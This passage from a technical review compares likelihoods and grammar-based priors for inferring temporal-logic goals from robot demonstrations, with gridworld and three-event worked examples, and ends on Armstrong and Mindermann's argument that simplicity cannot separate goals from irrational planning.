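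Violations can also come from faulty recording. If a robot dries off but its colour sensor misses the brown tile, the recorded trace breaks the drying rule even though the robot followed it. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, point out that earlier methods allow for wrong labels but mostly treat the traces as exact. They replace each trace with the set of all traces that differ from it in at most k yes-or-no entries. A formula fits a successful demonstration if at least one trace in the demonstration's set satisfies it. A five-step trace over four colours has 20 entries, so its set contains 21 traces when k = 1 and 211 when k = 2.

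In their tests on corrupted traces, this method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did. But the user has to know k, and a large k weakens the evidence. Even with k = 1, the observer can always attribute a single step onto lava to a sensor error, so a real crossing of one lava tile would not count against the rule "never touch red".

### The size principle

The fixed-noise score favours "true" because it is not a probability distribution over traces. Thousands of traces cannot each have probability 0.99. If the probabilities a goal assigns to traces must sum to one, a goal that many traces satisfy can give each of them only a small probability.

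Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, state the simplest version. If a concept h contains |h| objects and someone draws an example x from it at random, then

P(x | h) = 1/|h| if x is in h, and 0 otherwise.

The likelihood of n independent examples is (1/|h|)ⁿ, so the advantage of a smaller concept grows with every example that fits it (the size principle).

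Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the number game, in which people see a few numbers and judge which others belong to the same concept. The examples 2 and 8 fit both "even numbers" and "powers of two". Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers and seven powers of two, counting 1. Each example therefore favours "powers of two" by 50 to 7, and the pair favours it by about 51 to 1. If the prior favoured "even numbers" by 100 to 1, it would take three examples that fit both concepts to make "powers of two" more probable.

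The argument assumes that someone picked the examples from the concept. If the numbers came from elsewhere and someone only confirmed that they belonged, both concepts have the same likelihood and the prior alone decides between them. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, use the terms "strong sampling" for the first case and "weak sampling" for the second, and propose a mixture of the two:

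P(x | h) = (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h| if x is in h, and 0 otherwise.

Here |X| is the number of possible objects and θ is the probability that an example was drawn from the concept. With θ = 0.5, the examples 2 and 8 favour "powers of two" by about 26 to 1 instead of 51 to 1.

Navarro and colleagues use a mixture because real examples are often not independent. If someone tries four Australian beers, two of them the same brand, and all four are between 4 and 5 per cent alcohol, they have less evidence about beer in general than four independent draws would give. In two experiments, the researchers found that most people generalised as if they believed in some mixture, but θ varied widely from person to person.

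Other evidence on whether people follow the size principle is mixed. Peterson and Griffiths found that features shared by fewer objects tended to add more to people's judgements of similarity, as the principle predicts. This held in 31 of 32 sets of words, though the strength of the effect varied a lot, and in five sets of photographs. Bazigaran and Sohn compared several models with human answers in the number game, using a divergence measure where lower is better. Their standard Bayesian model scored 0.36, and a version with a yes-or-no likelihood scored 0.33, so removing the size principle did not worsen the fit. A version that ignored the prior and used only the likeliest concept scored 0.66.

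For goal inference, the objects are traces, and |φ| is the number of traces that satisfy the formula φ. There are about 9.8 million ten-step sequences of the gridworld's five kinds of tile, and about a million of them contain no red. By this count, each demonstration that avoids lava favours "never touch red" over "true" by about 9 to 1. But the count ignores the map. If the only lava is in a far corner, almost any walk avoids it, and the demonstrations are hardly evidence of caution. (Shah and colleagues avoid counting traces by counting the clauses in a formula, which *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) describes as an approximation that satisfies the size principle.)

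The size principle also makes overfitting worse. A formula that lists exactly the observed traces has the highest likelihood, because it describes the smallest set that contains them. Only the prior, or a grammar too restricted to express such a list, can keep that formula from scoring highest overall.

### Maximum entropy

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues take the map into account by replacing the count with the random satisfaction rate, the chance that an agent acting at random would satisfy the goal. They derive this from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out probability distribution that agrees with what the observer knows. Any other distribution would add an assumption the observer has no grounds for.

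Suppose the observer knows how the world responds to actions, and knows that the demonstrator achieves the goal φ in a fraction s of attempts. Let w(ξ) be the product of the world's transition probabilities along a trace ξ. The maximum entropy distribution then has the form

P(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) exp(λ φ(ξ)) / Z

where φ(ξ) is 1 if the trace satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The two unknown numbers, λ and Z, follow from two requirements. Let W₁ be the sum of w(ξ) over all traces that satisfy the goal, and W₀ the sum over all the others.

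1. The probabilities must sum to one, so Z = e^λ W₁ + W₀.
2. Successful traces must have total probability s, so e^λ W₁ / Z = s. It follows that W₀ / Z = 1 − s.
3. Substituting these back gives each successful trace a probability of w(ξ) s / W₁, and each failed trace a probability of w(ξ) (1 − s) / W₀.
4. An agent acting at random produces the trace ξ with probability w(ξ) / (W₁ + W₀), so its satisfaction rate is r = W₁ / (W₁ + W₀).

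Putting the last two steps together,

P(ξ | φ) = P(ξ | random) × s/r if ξ satisfies φ

P(ξ | φ) = P(ξ | random) × (1 − s)/(1 − r) if it does not.

The probability of the trace under random action is the same whatever the goal, so it cancels when the observer compares goals. For n demonstrations, of which k succeed, the rest of the log likelihood is

k ln(s/r) + (n − k) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)).

The observer usually does not know s and estimates it as k/n. The expression then becomes

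n × [s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r))].

The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability s and one with probability r. It is zero when the demonstrator succeeds exactly as often as a random agent, and it grows as the two rates move apart.

If every demonstration succeeds, s = 1 and the divergence is ln(1/r). Each demonstration then multiplies the likelihood by 1/r, as in the size principle, but with a probability in place of a count. If random action makes all traces equally likely, r is the fraction of traces that satisfy the goal, so the probability and the count rank goals identically.

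This likelihood handles failed demonstrations much better than a fixed noise rate does. Suppose again that five of six demonstrations succeed, and that a random agent would achieve the goal 5 per cent of the time. The successes contribute a factor of (0.833/0.05)⁵ and the failure a factor of 0.167/0.95. Their product favours the goal over "true" by about 226,000 to 1, whereas the fixed noise rate favoured "true" by 99 to 1.

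The divergence is the same for a goal and its negation. If five of six demonstrations reach yellow, "reach yellow" and "never reach yellow" get equal scores, because their success rates are equally far from the corresponding random rates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore add an assumption that rules out any goal at which the demonstrator does worse than chance.

The map now affects how strongly a demonstration supports the rule. If a random robot would avoid the lava 90 per cent of the time, each demonstration that avoids it multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Outweighing a prior of ten to one against the rule would then take 22 demonstrations. If a random robot would avoid the lava only 10 per cent of the time, one demonstration would make the odds even. Someone teaching a robot to avoid lava should therefore demonstrate in places where lava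 is hard to avoid by chance.

Computing r exactly can take a very long time, because in general it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. In the gridworld, however, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues needed only about 0.4 seconds per formula. They first estimated r roughly by random simulation, then computed it with an exact count. With five demonstrations, the drying rule scored highest among their 930 candidates.

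None of those candidates was detailed enough to list the demonstrations. Four directions and ten steps give about a million action sequences, so on a grid without slipping, a formula satisfied only by the five demonstrated sequences would have a random satisfaction rate of about 1 in 210,000. An observer with an unrestricted grammar would need a prior that strongly penalized such long formulas.

### When actions can slip

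The maximum entropy distribution has a flaw when the world is random. It raises the probability of successful traces as a whole, including the random outcomes that the agent doesn't control, so it assigns too high a probability to lucky outcomes when the agent has a goal.

Suppose a robot chooses between two routes to a charger. It reaches the charger 90 per cent of the time on the good route and 10 per cent of the time on the bad one, so a robot choosing at random succeeds half the time. Suppose also that the demonstrator succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The table gives the probability of each outcome under random choice, maximum entropy, and a corrected model called maximum causal entropy.

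| Route and outcome | Random choice | Maximum entropy | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good route, arrives | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.7875 |
| Good route, fails | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0875 |
| Bad route, arrives | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.0125 |
| Bad route, fails | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.1125 |

Under maximum entropy, a robot on the good route reaches the charger 97 per cent of the time, although the true rate is 90 per cent. A robot that takes the good route but fails through bad luck has acted as expected if it wanted to reach the charger. Yet maximum entropy gives this trace a lower probability than random choice does (0.02 against 0.05), so the trace counts as evidence against that goal. Taking the bad route and arriving by luck counts as evidence for it. Maximum causal entropy reverses both results.

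Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia get the corrected model by requiring that the agent's choices depend only on what has happened so far. The world then keeps its own probabilities and only the agent's choices change. The calculation works backwards from the end of the episode. For a history ξₜ at time t, a possible action a and an episode that ends at time T,

V(ξ_T) = θ φ(ξ_T)

Q(a, ξₜ) = the average of V(ξₜ₊₁) over what the world might do after action a

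V(ξₜ) = ln Σₐ exp Q(a, ξₜ) for t < T

and the agent chooses action a with probability exp(Q(a, ξₜ) − V(ξₜ)).

This is a soft version of the Bellman recursion, the standard method for finding optimal actions. It replaces the maximum of Q with the logarithm of a sum. The number θ measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. At θ = 0 the agent acts at random, and as θ grows its actions become closer to optimal. The observer adjusts θ until the predicted success rate matches the demonstrator's.

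In the two-route example, Q is 0.9θ for the good route and 0.1θ for the bad one. To succeed 80 per cent of the time, the robot must take the good route 87.5 per cent of the time, which gives θ ≈ 2.43. Setting the reward for success to 10 instead of 1 makes no difference, because θ adjusts to compensate.

To score a formula against a demonstration, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the demonstrator's actions, assuming the formula is the goal. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under every goal, so they cancel when formulas are compared. The observer therefore learns about the goal from what the demonstrator does after a slip, not from the slip itself.

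The recursion runs over histories. With four actions, two possible outcomes for each action and ten steps, there are about a billion complete histories. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compress the tree of histories into a binary decision diagram, which merges branches with identical futures and skips choices that can no longer affect success. For a given goal and world, the diagram's size grows at most linearly with the episode's length, so the recursion can run on the diagram instead of the full tree.

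The model was tested on the six unlabelled gridworld demonstrations, one of which fails. The table gives the natural logarithm of each goal's likelihood relative to "true".

| Goal | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| True (no goal) | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
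| All three (the demonstrator's task) | 27 |

The full task beats the runner-up by 12 nats, or about 163,000 to 1. In the grammar with future-time operators, adding "and never touch red" takes four more symbols. If the prior made a formula ten times less probable for each extra symbol, the full task would still lead by about 16 to 1. With a factor of a hundred, the observer would infer a goal that allows the robot to cross lava.

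The three rules score −22, 5 and −10 separately, which sums to −27, but together they score +27. "Avoid lava" explains the demonstrations far worse than random action does, probably because a robot with no other aim would have kept well clear of the lava, while these demonstrators took risks to reach the charger. An observer who tested each rule alone and discarded those that scored below zero would discard two of the three correct rules. The older likelihood could not have produced these negative scores when s is estimated from the data, because a KL divergence is never negative.

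A second test used a single failed demonstration. An agent tries to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, but slips and fails, though its intention is fairly clear to a person watching. The observer assumes a success rate of 0.9. The causal model gave the full task more than three times the likelihood of "avoid red", "reach yellow" or "true". The older model ranked the full task last, about nine times less likely than "true" (reading the published figures as base-2 logarithms, since natural logarithms would not fit the model's formula). It scores a failed trace as (1 − s)/(1 − r), where s is the assumed success rate and r is a random agent's success rate. Harder goals have a lower r and so a lower score, which means a failure counts more against a hard goal than an easy one, however sensible the agent's choices were.

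### Negative and contrasting examples

Some traces show the observer what the demonstrator did not want. A robot that crosses red lava and then reaches a yellow charger satisfies "reach yellow" but not "reach yellow and never touch red". If someone labels that trace a failure, and labels are wrong 1 per cent of the time, the label favours the longer goal by 99 to 1. On a map where random robots avoid the lava 90 per cent of the time, it would take about 44 successful demonstrations to provide as much evidence.

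Kim and colleagues use such traces to explain how two groups of plans differ. Their program, BayesLTL, searches for formulas that are true of the traces in one group and false of those in the other. A trace in the first group contributes 1 − α if it satisfies the formula and α otherwise. A trace in the second contributes 1 − β if it violates the formula and β otherwise. Every trace in the second group satisfies the formula "true" and so lowers its score, which rules the formula out without the size principle.

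Kim and colleagues consider candidate formulas that are conjunctions built from one of seven templates, such as "always p" or "p until q". The prior multiplies a formula's probability by 0.7 for each extra clause. With the noise rates α and β both at 0.01, one more misclassified trace lowers a formula's likelihood by a factor of 99, about the same penalty as 13 extra clauses. If the noise rates were 0.25, one trace would offset only about three clauses. Higher noise rates therefore give the prior more influence relative to the data, although Kim and colleagues report that their results held up under a range of settings.

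They tested the program on six standard planning domains, with 20 traces in each group. It separated the groups with an average accuracy between 0.94 and 1.00. They then swapped a quarter of the traces between the groups, and the inferred formulas still classified the original traces with an average accuracy above 0.9. Neider and Gavran's program, which looks for a formula that fits every trace, found no solution when a tenth or more of the traces were swapped.

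BayesLTL usually found many formulas that separated the groups about equally well, averaging more than 100 in one setting. Some differed only by a clause that was always true. For example, adding "and eventually the earth is round" to "eventually hold block A and eventually hold block B" doesn't change how well the formula separates two groups. Both versions have the same likelihood, so the choice between them depends entirely on the prior's factor of 0.7. A likelihood based on random satisfaction rates would not help either, because the added clause doesn't change which traces satisfy the formula.

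In a test on simulated air combat, an expert sorted 24 missions into 16 successes and 8 failures. The program found ten formulas with an accuracy of 0.96. One required that friendly losses always stay below 25 per cent and that nobody ever shoot at the strike aircraft. None was the expert's criterion, which combined different templates and therefore could not be expressed in the program's language.

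Comparing successful and failed demonstrations can also miss part of the goal. If both successful and failed robots stay out of the red lava, "never touch red" doesn't separate them, so the comparison gives no reason to include it in the formula. Failures can also be hard to collect. Roy and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where a failure might mean hitting a pedestrian.

### Choosing a likelihood

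The choice depends mainly on whether the observer has labelled failures and on how well it knows the environment.

| What the observer has | Suitable likelihood | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled successes and failures, but no model of the environment | Fixed noise rates for both groups | Missing rules that both groups follow |
| The same, with unreliable sensors | Groups of possible traces, as in Fahim and colleagues | Explaining away real violations |
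| Successes only, and a way to count the traces that satisfy each goal | Size principle | Treating unlikely traces as if they were as easy to produce as any other |
| Unlabelled attempts in a known environment where actions work reliably | Maximum entropy | Ignoring which of several successful routes the demonstrator took |
| Unlabelled attempts in a known environment where actions can slip | Maximum causal entropy | Errors in the transition probabilities |

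In a deterministic environment, maximum entropy scoring requires only the random satisfaction rate and the number of successes, so there is little reason to compute the full recursion. An observer with a simulator but no explicit transition probabilities can estimate this rate by running random agents, though estimating a very small rate takes many runs. For goals written as programs, an observer can instead run a planner on each candidate and compare the result with the observed behaviour.

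The two entropy models also need a success rate. Estimating it from the data works reasonably well with several demonstrations, but with only one the estimate is always 0 or 1. If that demonstration fails, an estimate of 0 rules out every goal the demonstration did not achieve, including the true one, unless a random agent could never achieve that goal either. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoided this in their single-demonstration test by fixing the rate at 0.9. An observer who knows roughly how skilled the demonstrator is can also fix the rate.

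All of these likelihoods multiply the evidence from separate demonstrations as if they were independent. If a person repeats the same route six times out of habit, an accidental feature of that route is counted as evidence six times. The mixture proposed by Navarro and colleagues suggests a rough correction: count n related demonstrations as some smaller number θn. With θ = 0.5, six successful demonstrations of a goal with a random satisfaction rate of 0.1 would favour it over "true" by a thousand to one instead of a million to one.

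## Setting the prior over formulas and seeing what it decides

The six gridworld demonstrations favour the demonstrator's full task over the plain goal "recharge" by 22 nats, or about 3.6 billion to one. But the full task takes a much longer formula, and a grammar can easily make that formula a trillion times less probable than F yellow, the formula for "recharge", before the observer sees any demonstrations. The goal the observer infers therefore depends on the numbers someone chooses for the grammar's rules.

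### Building formulas at random

In a probabilistic grammar each rule has a probability, and the prior probability of a formula is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023) uses such a prior for visual concepts and follows work by Goodman and colleagues from 2008. Their grammar, which *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes, generated logical rules about the features of objects. The same method works for temporal formulas. Here is a small grammar with four propositions:

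| Symbol | Probability of each | Empty slots it opens |
|---|---|---|
| The four propositions | 0.125 | 0 |
| ¬, F, G | 0.1 | 1 |
| ∧, U | 0.1 | 2 |

A formula starts as one empty slot. The observer draws a symbol to fill it, then fills any slots that symbol opens in the same way, until none are left. To get F a, the observer has to draw F and then a, which has probability 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125. To get ¬b U a, which means that a happens and b does not happen before it, the observer has to draw U, ¬, b and then a, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.125 × 0.125, or about 0.00016.

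The process defines a proper prior over finite formulas only if it stops with probability 1. Filling a slot opens 3 × 0.1 × 1 + 2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 new slots on average, so the expected number of open slots after k rounds is 0.7ᵏ. This is about 0.03 after ten rounds and approaches zero as k grows, so the formula is finite with probability 1. Its mean size m satisfies m = 1 + 0.7m, which gives about 3.3 symbols.

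Other weights can fail this test. Suppose each proposition has probability 0.05, ∧ and U have 0.25 each, and the rest stay the same. Filling a slot now opens 1.3 new ones on average. The probability x that a formula ever finishes is the smallest solution of x = 0.2 + 0.3x + 0.5x², which is 0.4, so 60 per cent of the prior goes to formulas that never end. Stolcke and Segal (1994), in *Precise n-gram Probabilities from Stochastic Context-free Grammars*, give an example in which a symbol becomes a word with probability p or splits into two copies of itself. The usual equations give an expected length of p/(2p − 1), which at p = 0.4 is −2, an impossible value. They recommend a test that Booth and Thompson published in 1973, which also covers grammars with several kinds of slot. The same mathematics can be used to determine whether a family line must eventually die out, as *Conditions on Consistency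 of Probabilistic Tree Adjoining Grammars* explains.

### What the weights favour

The grammar in the table passes the test, but a designer would probably not have chosen its prior on purpose. Half of the prior goes to single propositions. In LTL a bare proposition is a statement about step 0, so the goal "yellow" succeeds or fails before the robot has done anything. The same is true of every formula without F, G or U, and together these formulas get 59 per cent of the prior. If the robot starts on a plain tile, 54 of those 59 points go to goals that have already failed and the other 5 to goals that have already succeeded. Requiring every formula to begin with a temporal operator, as the templates do, removes most of the wasted probability.

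The choice of operators matters as much as the weights. Suppose the designer replaces U with a primitive called "before", gives it the same probability of 0.1, and defines "a before b" to mean ¬b U a. The goal now takes three symbols instead of four, and its prior rises from 0.00016 to 0.0016. If each demonstration doubles the odds in favour of the goal, that tenfold increase has the same effect as about 3.3 demonstrations, even though nothing about the demonstrator has changed. Romano, Salles and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian validation of grammar productions for the language of thought*, propose testing an experimenter's chosen primitives for this kind of reason.

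The size of the vocabulary has a similar effect. If the designer adds four propositions to the original four and splits the same total probability evenly among all eight, each occurrence of a proposition in a formula halves the formula's prior. F yellow has one occurrence, so it becomes half as probable. The full gridworld task has five, so it becomes 32 times less probable, even if the new propositions are irrelevant to the task.

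One compact way to write the gridworld's drying rule is ¬F(blue ∧ (¬brown U yellow)), meaning that the robot never steps on blue and then reaches yellow without touching brown in between. The full task, F yellow ∧ G ¬red ∧ ¬F(blue ∧ (¬brown U yellow)), has fifteen symbols and a prior of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. After combining this prior with the likelihoods that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia published, the full task is still about 20 times as probable as the same task without the lava rule, the formula closest to it in likelihood. But F yellow alone is about 1,100 times as probable as the full task, because its prior is four trillion times higher, which outweighs how much worse it explains the demonstrations.

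An observer with this grammar would therefore conclude from six demonstrations that the robot only wants to recharge. The observer would need two more demonstrations, as informative as the first six were on average, to favor the full task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia chose among eight listed goals, so they did not have to overcome such a prior.

### Formulas and concepts

The calculation for the full task counted one formula, but many formulas express the same concept. The three clauses can appear in any order and be bracketed in two ways, which gives 12 arrangements. The conjunction inside the drying rule can be reversed, and each of the two "never"s can be written as ¬F or G¬. That makes 96 formulas of the same length with the same meaning. Adding up their probabilities reduces the lead of F yellow from about 1,100 to 1 to about 12 to 1, and one more average demonstration would reverse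 it.

A prior over formulas thus implies a prior over concepts, in which each concept receives the total probability of its spellings. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) defines the two separately, since a simplicity prior applies to the written form and a demonstrator is trying to satisfy the concept. Goals of equal length can differ greatly in their number of spellings. "Visit a, b, c and d in any order" is F a ∧ F b ∧ F c ∧ F d, and "Visit them in that order" is F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F(c ∧ F d))). Both formulas have eleven symbols and the same probability. Rearranging the conjunctions gives 120 spellings of the first goal and eight of the second, so the unordered goal starts with fifteen times the probability. This preference arises because "and" is symmetric and the nested formula can be rearranged in fewer ways, not because of what people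 want.

Redundancy grows with length. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) counted arithmetic programs of increasing length and found that the number of valid programs grew exponentially, far faster than the number of distinct functions they computed.

Mathematicians have studied the implied prior in detail for formulas without temporal operators. *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions* (Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues, 2014) considers formulas made of "and", "or" and n variables, each of which may be negated. It draws uniformly from formulas of a given size and lets the size grow without limit, so the draw has no preference for short formulas. Simple functions are still more probable. For large n, the probability of a function is within a constant factor of 1/n^L, where L is the size of the smallest formula that computes it. "Exactly one of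 x and y is true" has L = 7, so doubling the number of variables makes it about 128 times less probable. "Always true" and "always false" have L = 0 and keep a fixed share of the probability however many variables there are.

This bias towards simple functions depends on how the formulas are drawn. Daxner and colleagues measure a formula's size by counting all its symbols. In earlier work that counted only the variables, the share of the two constant functions shrank towards zero as n grew. *And/or trees* (2015) reports that growing the formula's tree in a different way gives a radically different distribution over functions. *The Boolean Functions Computed by Random Boolean Formulas* describes broad conditions under which deeper and deeper formulas approach a uniform distribution over all functions, with no preference for simple ones. Since the rule probabilities alone can be misleading,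 an observer has to calculate the distribution over functions or draw samples from it to know what a grammar favours.

One remedy is to allow only one spelling of each concept, for example by requiring clauses in alphabetical order. Another is to group formulas by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group. Chan and Cotterell (2026) do this for Python programs in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*. Their prior is a language model's probability for the program's text, so two programs that do the same thing can have very different priors. They run each candidate on a fixed sample of inputs and group the programs whose outputs are identical. The learner then asks a user for the correct output on chosen inputs until one group has more than half of the probability.

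Chan and Cotterell prove that this procedure returns a wrong class only if some class with a higher prior fits every answer received. They also bound the number of questions. If each answer is guaranteed to carry at least one bit of information, a target class with a prior of one in a thousand needs at most nine questions, and one with a prior of one in a million needs at most nineteen. Correcting a poor prior therefore takes fairly few questions when the observer can choose them well, but an observer who only watches depends on the evidence the demonstrator provides.

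### Three events, worked by hand

A small example that can be worked out by hand shows how the prior and the likelihood each affect the inferred goal. A demonstrator chooses the order of three events, a, b and c, each of which happens once, so there are six possible orders. The goal may be no constraint, a single rule such as "a before b", or two such rules joined by "and". Two rules can allow only one order, as in "a before b and b before c", or two orders, as in "a before c and b before c", which only requires c to come last.

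The prior gives weight 1/2 to no constraint, 1/24 to each of the six single rules, and 1/144 to each pair of rules. It excludes longer formulas, and the weights need not add up to one because Bayes' rule rescales them. The demonstrator picks uniformly among the orders that the goal permits, so if there are k of them, each has probability 1/k.

Suppose the first two demonstrations are both abc. Multiplying each prior weight by the likelihood gives:

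- no constraint: 1/2 × (1/6)² = 1/72
- the three single rules that fit: 3 × 1/24 × (1/3)² = 1/72
- the two pairs that fit and permit two orders: 2 × 1/144 × (1/2)² = 1/288
- the full order abc: 1/144 × 1² = 1/144

In units of 1/288 these are 4, 4, 1 and 2, which add up to 11. The full order has 2/11 of the posterior, or 18 per cent, and the formula with no constraint has 36 per cent. The next table shows the same calculation through three demonstrations of abc and then one of bac.

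| Goal | After abc | After two | After three | After a fourth, bac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 60% | 36% | 15% | 21% |
| One rule | 30% | 36% | 30% | 56% |
| Two rules, two orders permitted | 5% | 9% | 11% | 23% |
| Full order abc | 5% | 18% | 44% | 0% |

The full order starts 72 times less probable than no constraint, but each abc demonstration multiplies its odds relative to no constraint by six, so it becomes the more probable of the two on the third. The fourth demonstration eliminates the full order, and most of the probability moves to weaker versions of it. "A before c" and "b before c" have 28 per cent each, and "c last", which combines them, has 23 per cent. The observer can move to these weaker goals, which the evidence still supports, only because the grammar gave them some probability from the start.

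Other choices lead to quite different conclusions from the same four demonstrations:

| Prior and likelihood | Full order after one, two and three abc | No constraint after bac |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5%, 18%, 44% | 21% |
| Each pair of rules counted twice, once for each way of writing it | 9%, 29%, 57% | 17% |
| Equal prior on all 19 distinct goals | 32%, 54%, 73% | 1% |
| Original prior, but every goal that fits gets the same likelihood | 1%, 1%, 1% | 85% |
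| Full orders only | 100%, 100%, 100% | No answer |

In the second row, the only change is that the observer counts "a before b and b before c" and "b before c and a before b" as separate formulas. This raises the probability of the full order after three demonstrations from 44 to 57 per cent. In the third row, the prior gives each concept equal probability, which makes the full order the most probable concept after a single demonstration. After bac, the probability of "c last" is 71 per cent.

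The calculation in the fourth row does not account for how restrictive each goal is, so no goal gains from the size principle. "No constraint" has a probability of 77 per cent after one abc and would still have 77 per cent after a hundred, because every repetition fits all the surviving goals equally well. The posterior changes only when bac rules out some of these goals, which makes "no constraint" more probable still.

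The last row is the fixed list again. An observer who considers only the six complete orders is certain after one demonstration, and then bac has probability zero under the only goal left. Allowing for mistakes avoids the contradiction but not the wrong answer. If the demonstrator follows the intended order 95 per cent of the time and produces each of the other five 1 per cent of the time, three demonstrations of abc and one of bac favour the order abc over bac by about 9,000 to 1. The observer treats bac as a slip. It cannot consider the possibility that a and b may come in either order, since no goal on its list permits that. (Shah and colleagues measured effects of this kind by comparing three priors over task orders.)

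### Description length and the choice of language

Many authors state their prior as a preference for short descriptions, without mentioning a grammar. This is nearly equivalent to defining the prior with a grammar, because taking the negative base-2 logarithm of a formula's prior turns the product of rule probabilities into a sum of lengths in bits. In the four-proposition grammar, a proposition adds 3 bits and an operator about 3.3, so F a is 6.3 bits long and ¬b U a is 12.6. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) describes the same equivalence for DreamCoder, a system that writes programs from a library of functions.

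*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* applies this idea to automata. The size of an automaton is the number of bits needed to write down its states and the transitions between them, and its prior is proportional to e^(−size). The most probable task is then the one that minimises

size + θ × surprise

where surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the likelihood and θ sets how heavily the evidence counts. The experiments use θ = 1. In a standard binary code each extra bit halves the probability. Here it divides the probability by e, or about 2.7, so size counts about 1.4 times as much as it would under such a code. That is a choice about the prior too, even though it looks like a detail of notation.

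Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues make another choice of this kind in the same experiments. Before inferring anything, they delete the plain tiles from each trace and merge repeated colours into one, which they acknowledge favours automata that do not count steps. With this preprocessing, two demonstrations were enough for the program to find an automaton that included the drying rule and failure after touching lava. The automaton differed from the true task on some other traces. On that map, with a limit of 15 steps, those differences hardly affected behaviour, and many of the competing automata had exactly the same score.

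A goal's length depends on the language it is written in, as with the light switch, so "prefer the simplest goal" is incomplete advice unless it also specifies the language.

A well-known theorem seems to solve this problem. The complexity of an object, in the sense introduced by Kolmogorov and others in the 1960s, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, the invariance theorem guarantees a constant c such that

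|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every object x

where K_A and K_B are the complexities in the two languages. A program in A can begin with an interpreter for B and then continue in B, so it never needs to be longer than the B program by more than the length of the interpreter. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, and adds that the constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough strings.

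Goal inference works with little data, so the choice of description language can outweigh the evidence. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. The six gridworld demonstrations separated the full task from F yellow by 32 bits, or about 5 bits each. If a change of language shifted the prior between them by 200 bits, it would take about 38 demonstrations to offset it. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls this dependence on the language "a fundamental problem" for short sequences, because any given sequence is as simple as possible in some language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) makes the same point about prediction. After a run of zeros, a natural description language favours another zero, while a "gruesome" one treats zeros followed by ones as the simpler pattern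 and so favours a switch.

The theorem doesn't cover most goal grammars. It requires a language in which one can write an interpreter, or at least define a new word and reuse it, and LTL has no definitions. If a programming language lacks the operator "before", one can define it, and the definition adds to the program's length only once. In the grammar with U, every use of "a before b" adds 3.3 bits, so a goal with five such rules is about a hundred thousand times less probable than in the grammar with "before", and the penalty grows without limit as rules are added. Artale and colleagues proved exponential gaps in length between past-time and future-time formulas, so no constant can bound the difference between those two languages.

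Defenders of simplicity priors reply that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate, which is right for prediction. When the prior comes from program length, the number of wrong predictions on a computable yes-or-no sequence is at most the sequence's complexity, and changing the language changes that bound only by a constant (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016)). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests putting existing knowledge before the new data so that the sequence is never short. For goals, that might mean starting from records of what people have wanted, or fitting the grammar's weights to goals people have set.

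The reply fails for an observer who has to act on the inferred goal. Leike and Hutter (2015) found in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a badly chosen language can drastically misdirect AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses this kind of prior to choose its actions. The prior affects which actions the agent tries, and so which evidence it sees. An observer who only watches has a related problem. If the map has no lava, "recharge" and "recharge and never touch lava" lead to the same behaviour, so every demonstration has the same probability under both goals, and their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds however long the observer watches. When a robot acting on the inferred goal moves to a map with lava, the prior alone determines how it treats the lava.

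*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over many languages, using a second prior to weight them. This removes the risk of picking a single terrible language, but someone still has to choose the second prior.

### Goals and irrationality

When a map has no lava, a better map might resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no map can resolve. They ask what an observer could infer about a person who may be irrational in unknown ways. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the person's complete policy π. The observer has to split π into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases.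 A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π.

Without further assumptions, any reward function is possible. For any R there is a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π, and that planner is compatible with R. A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help, because three absurd pairs are always among the simplest:

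- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere, so the person wants nothing
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, so the person wants to do exactly what they do
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the lowest reward, with the negative of that reward function

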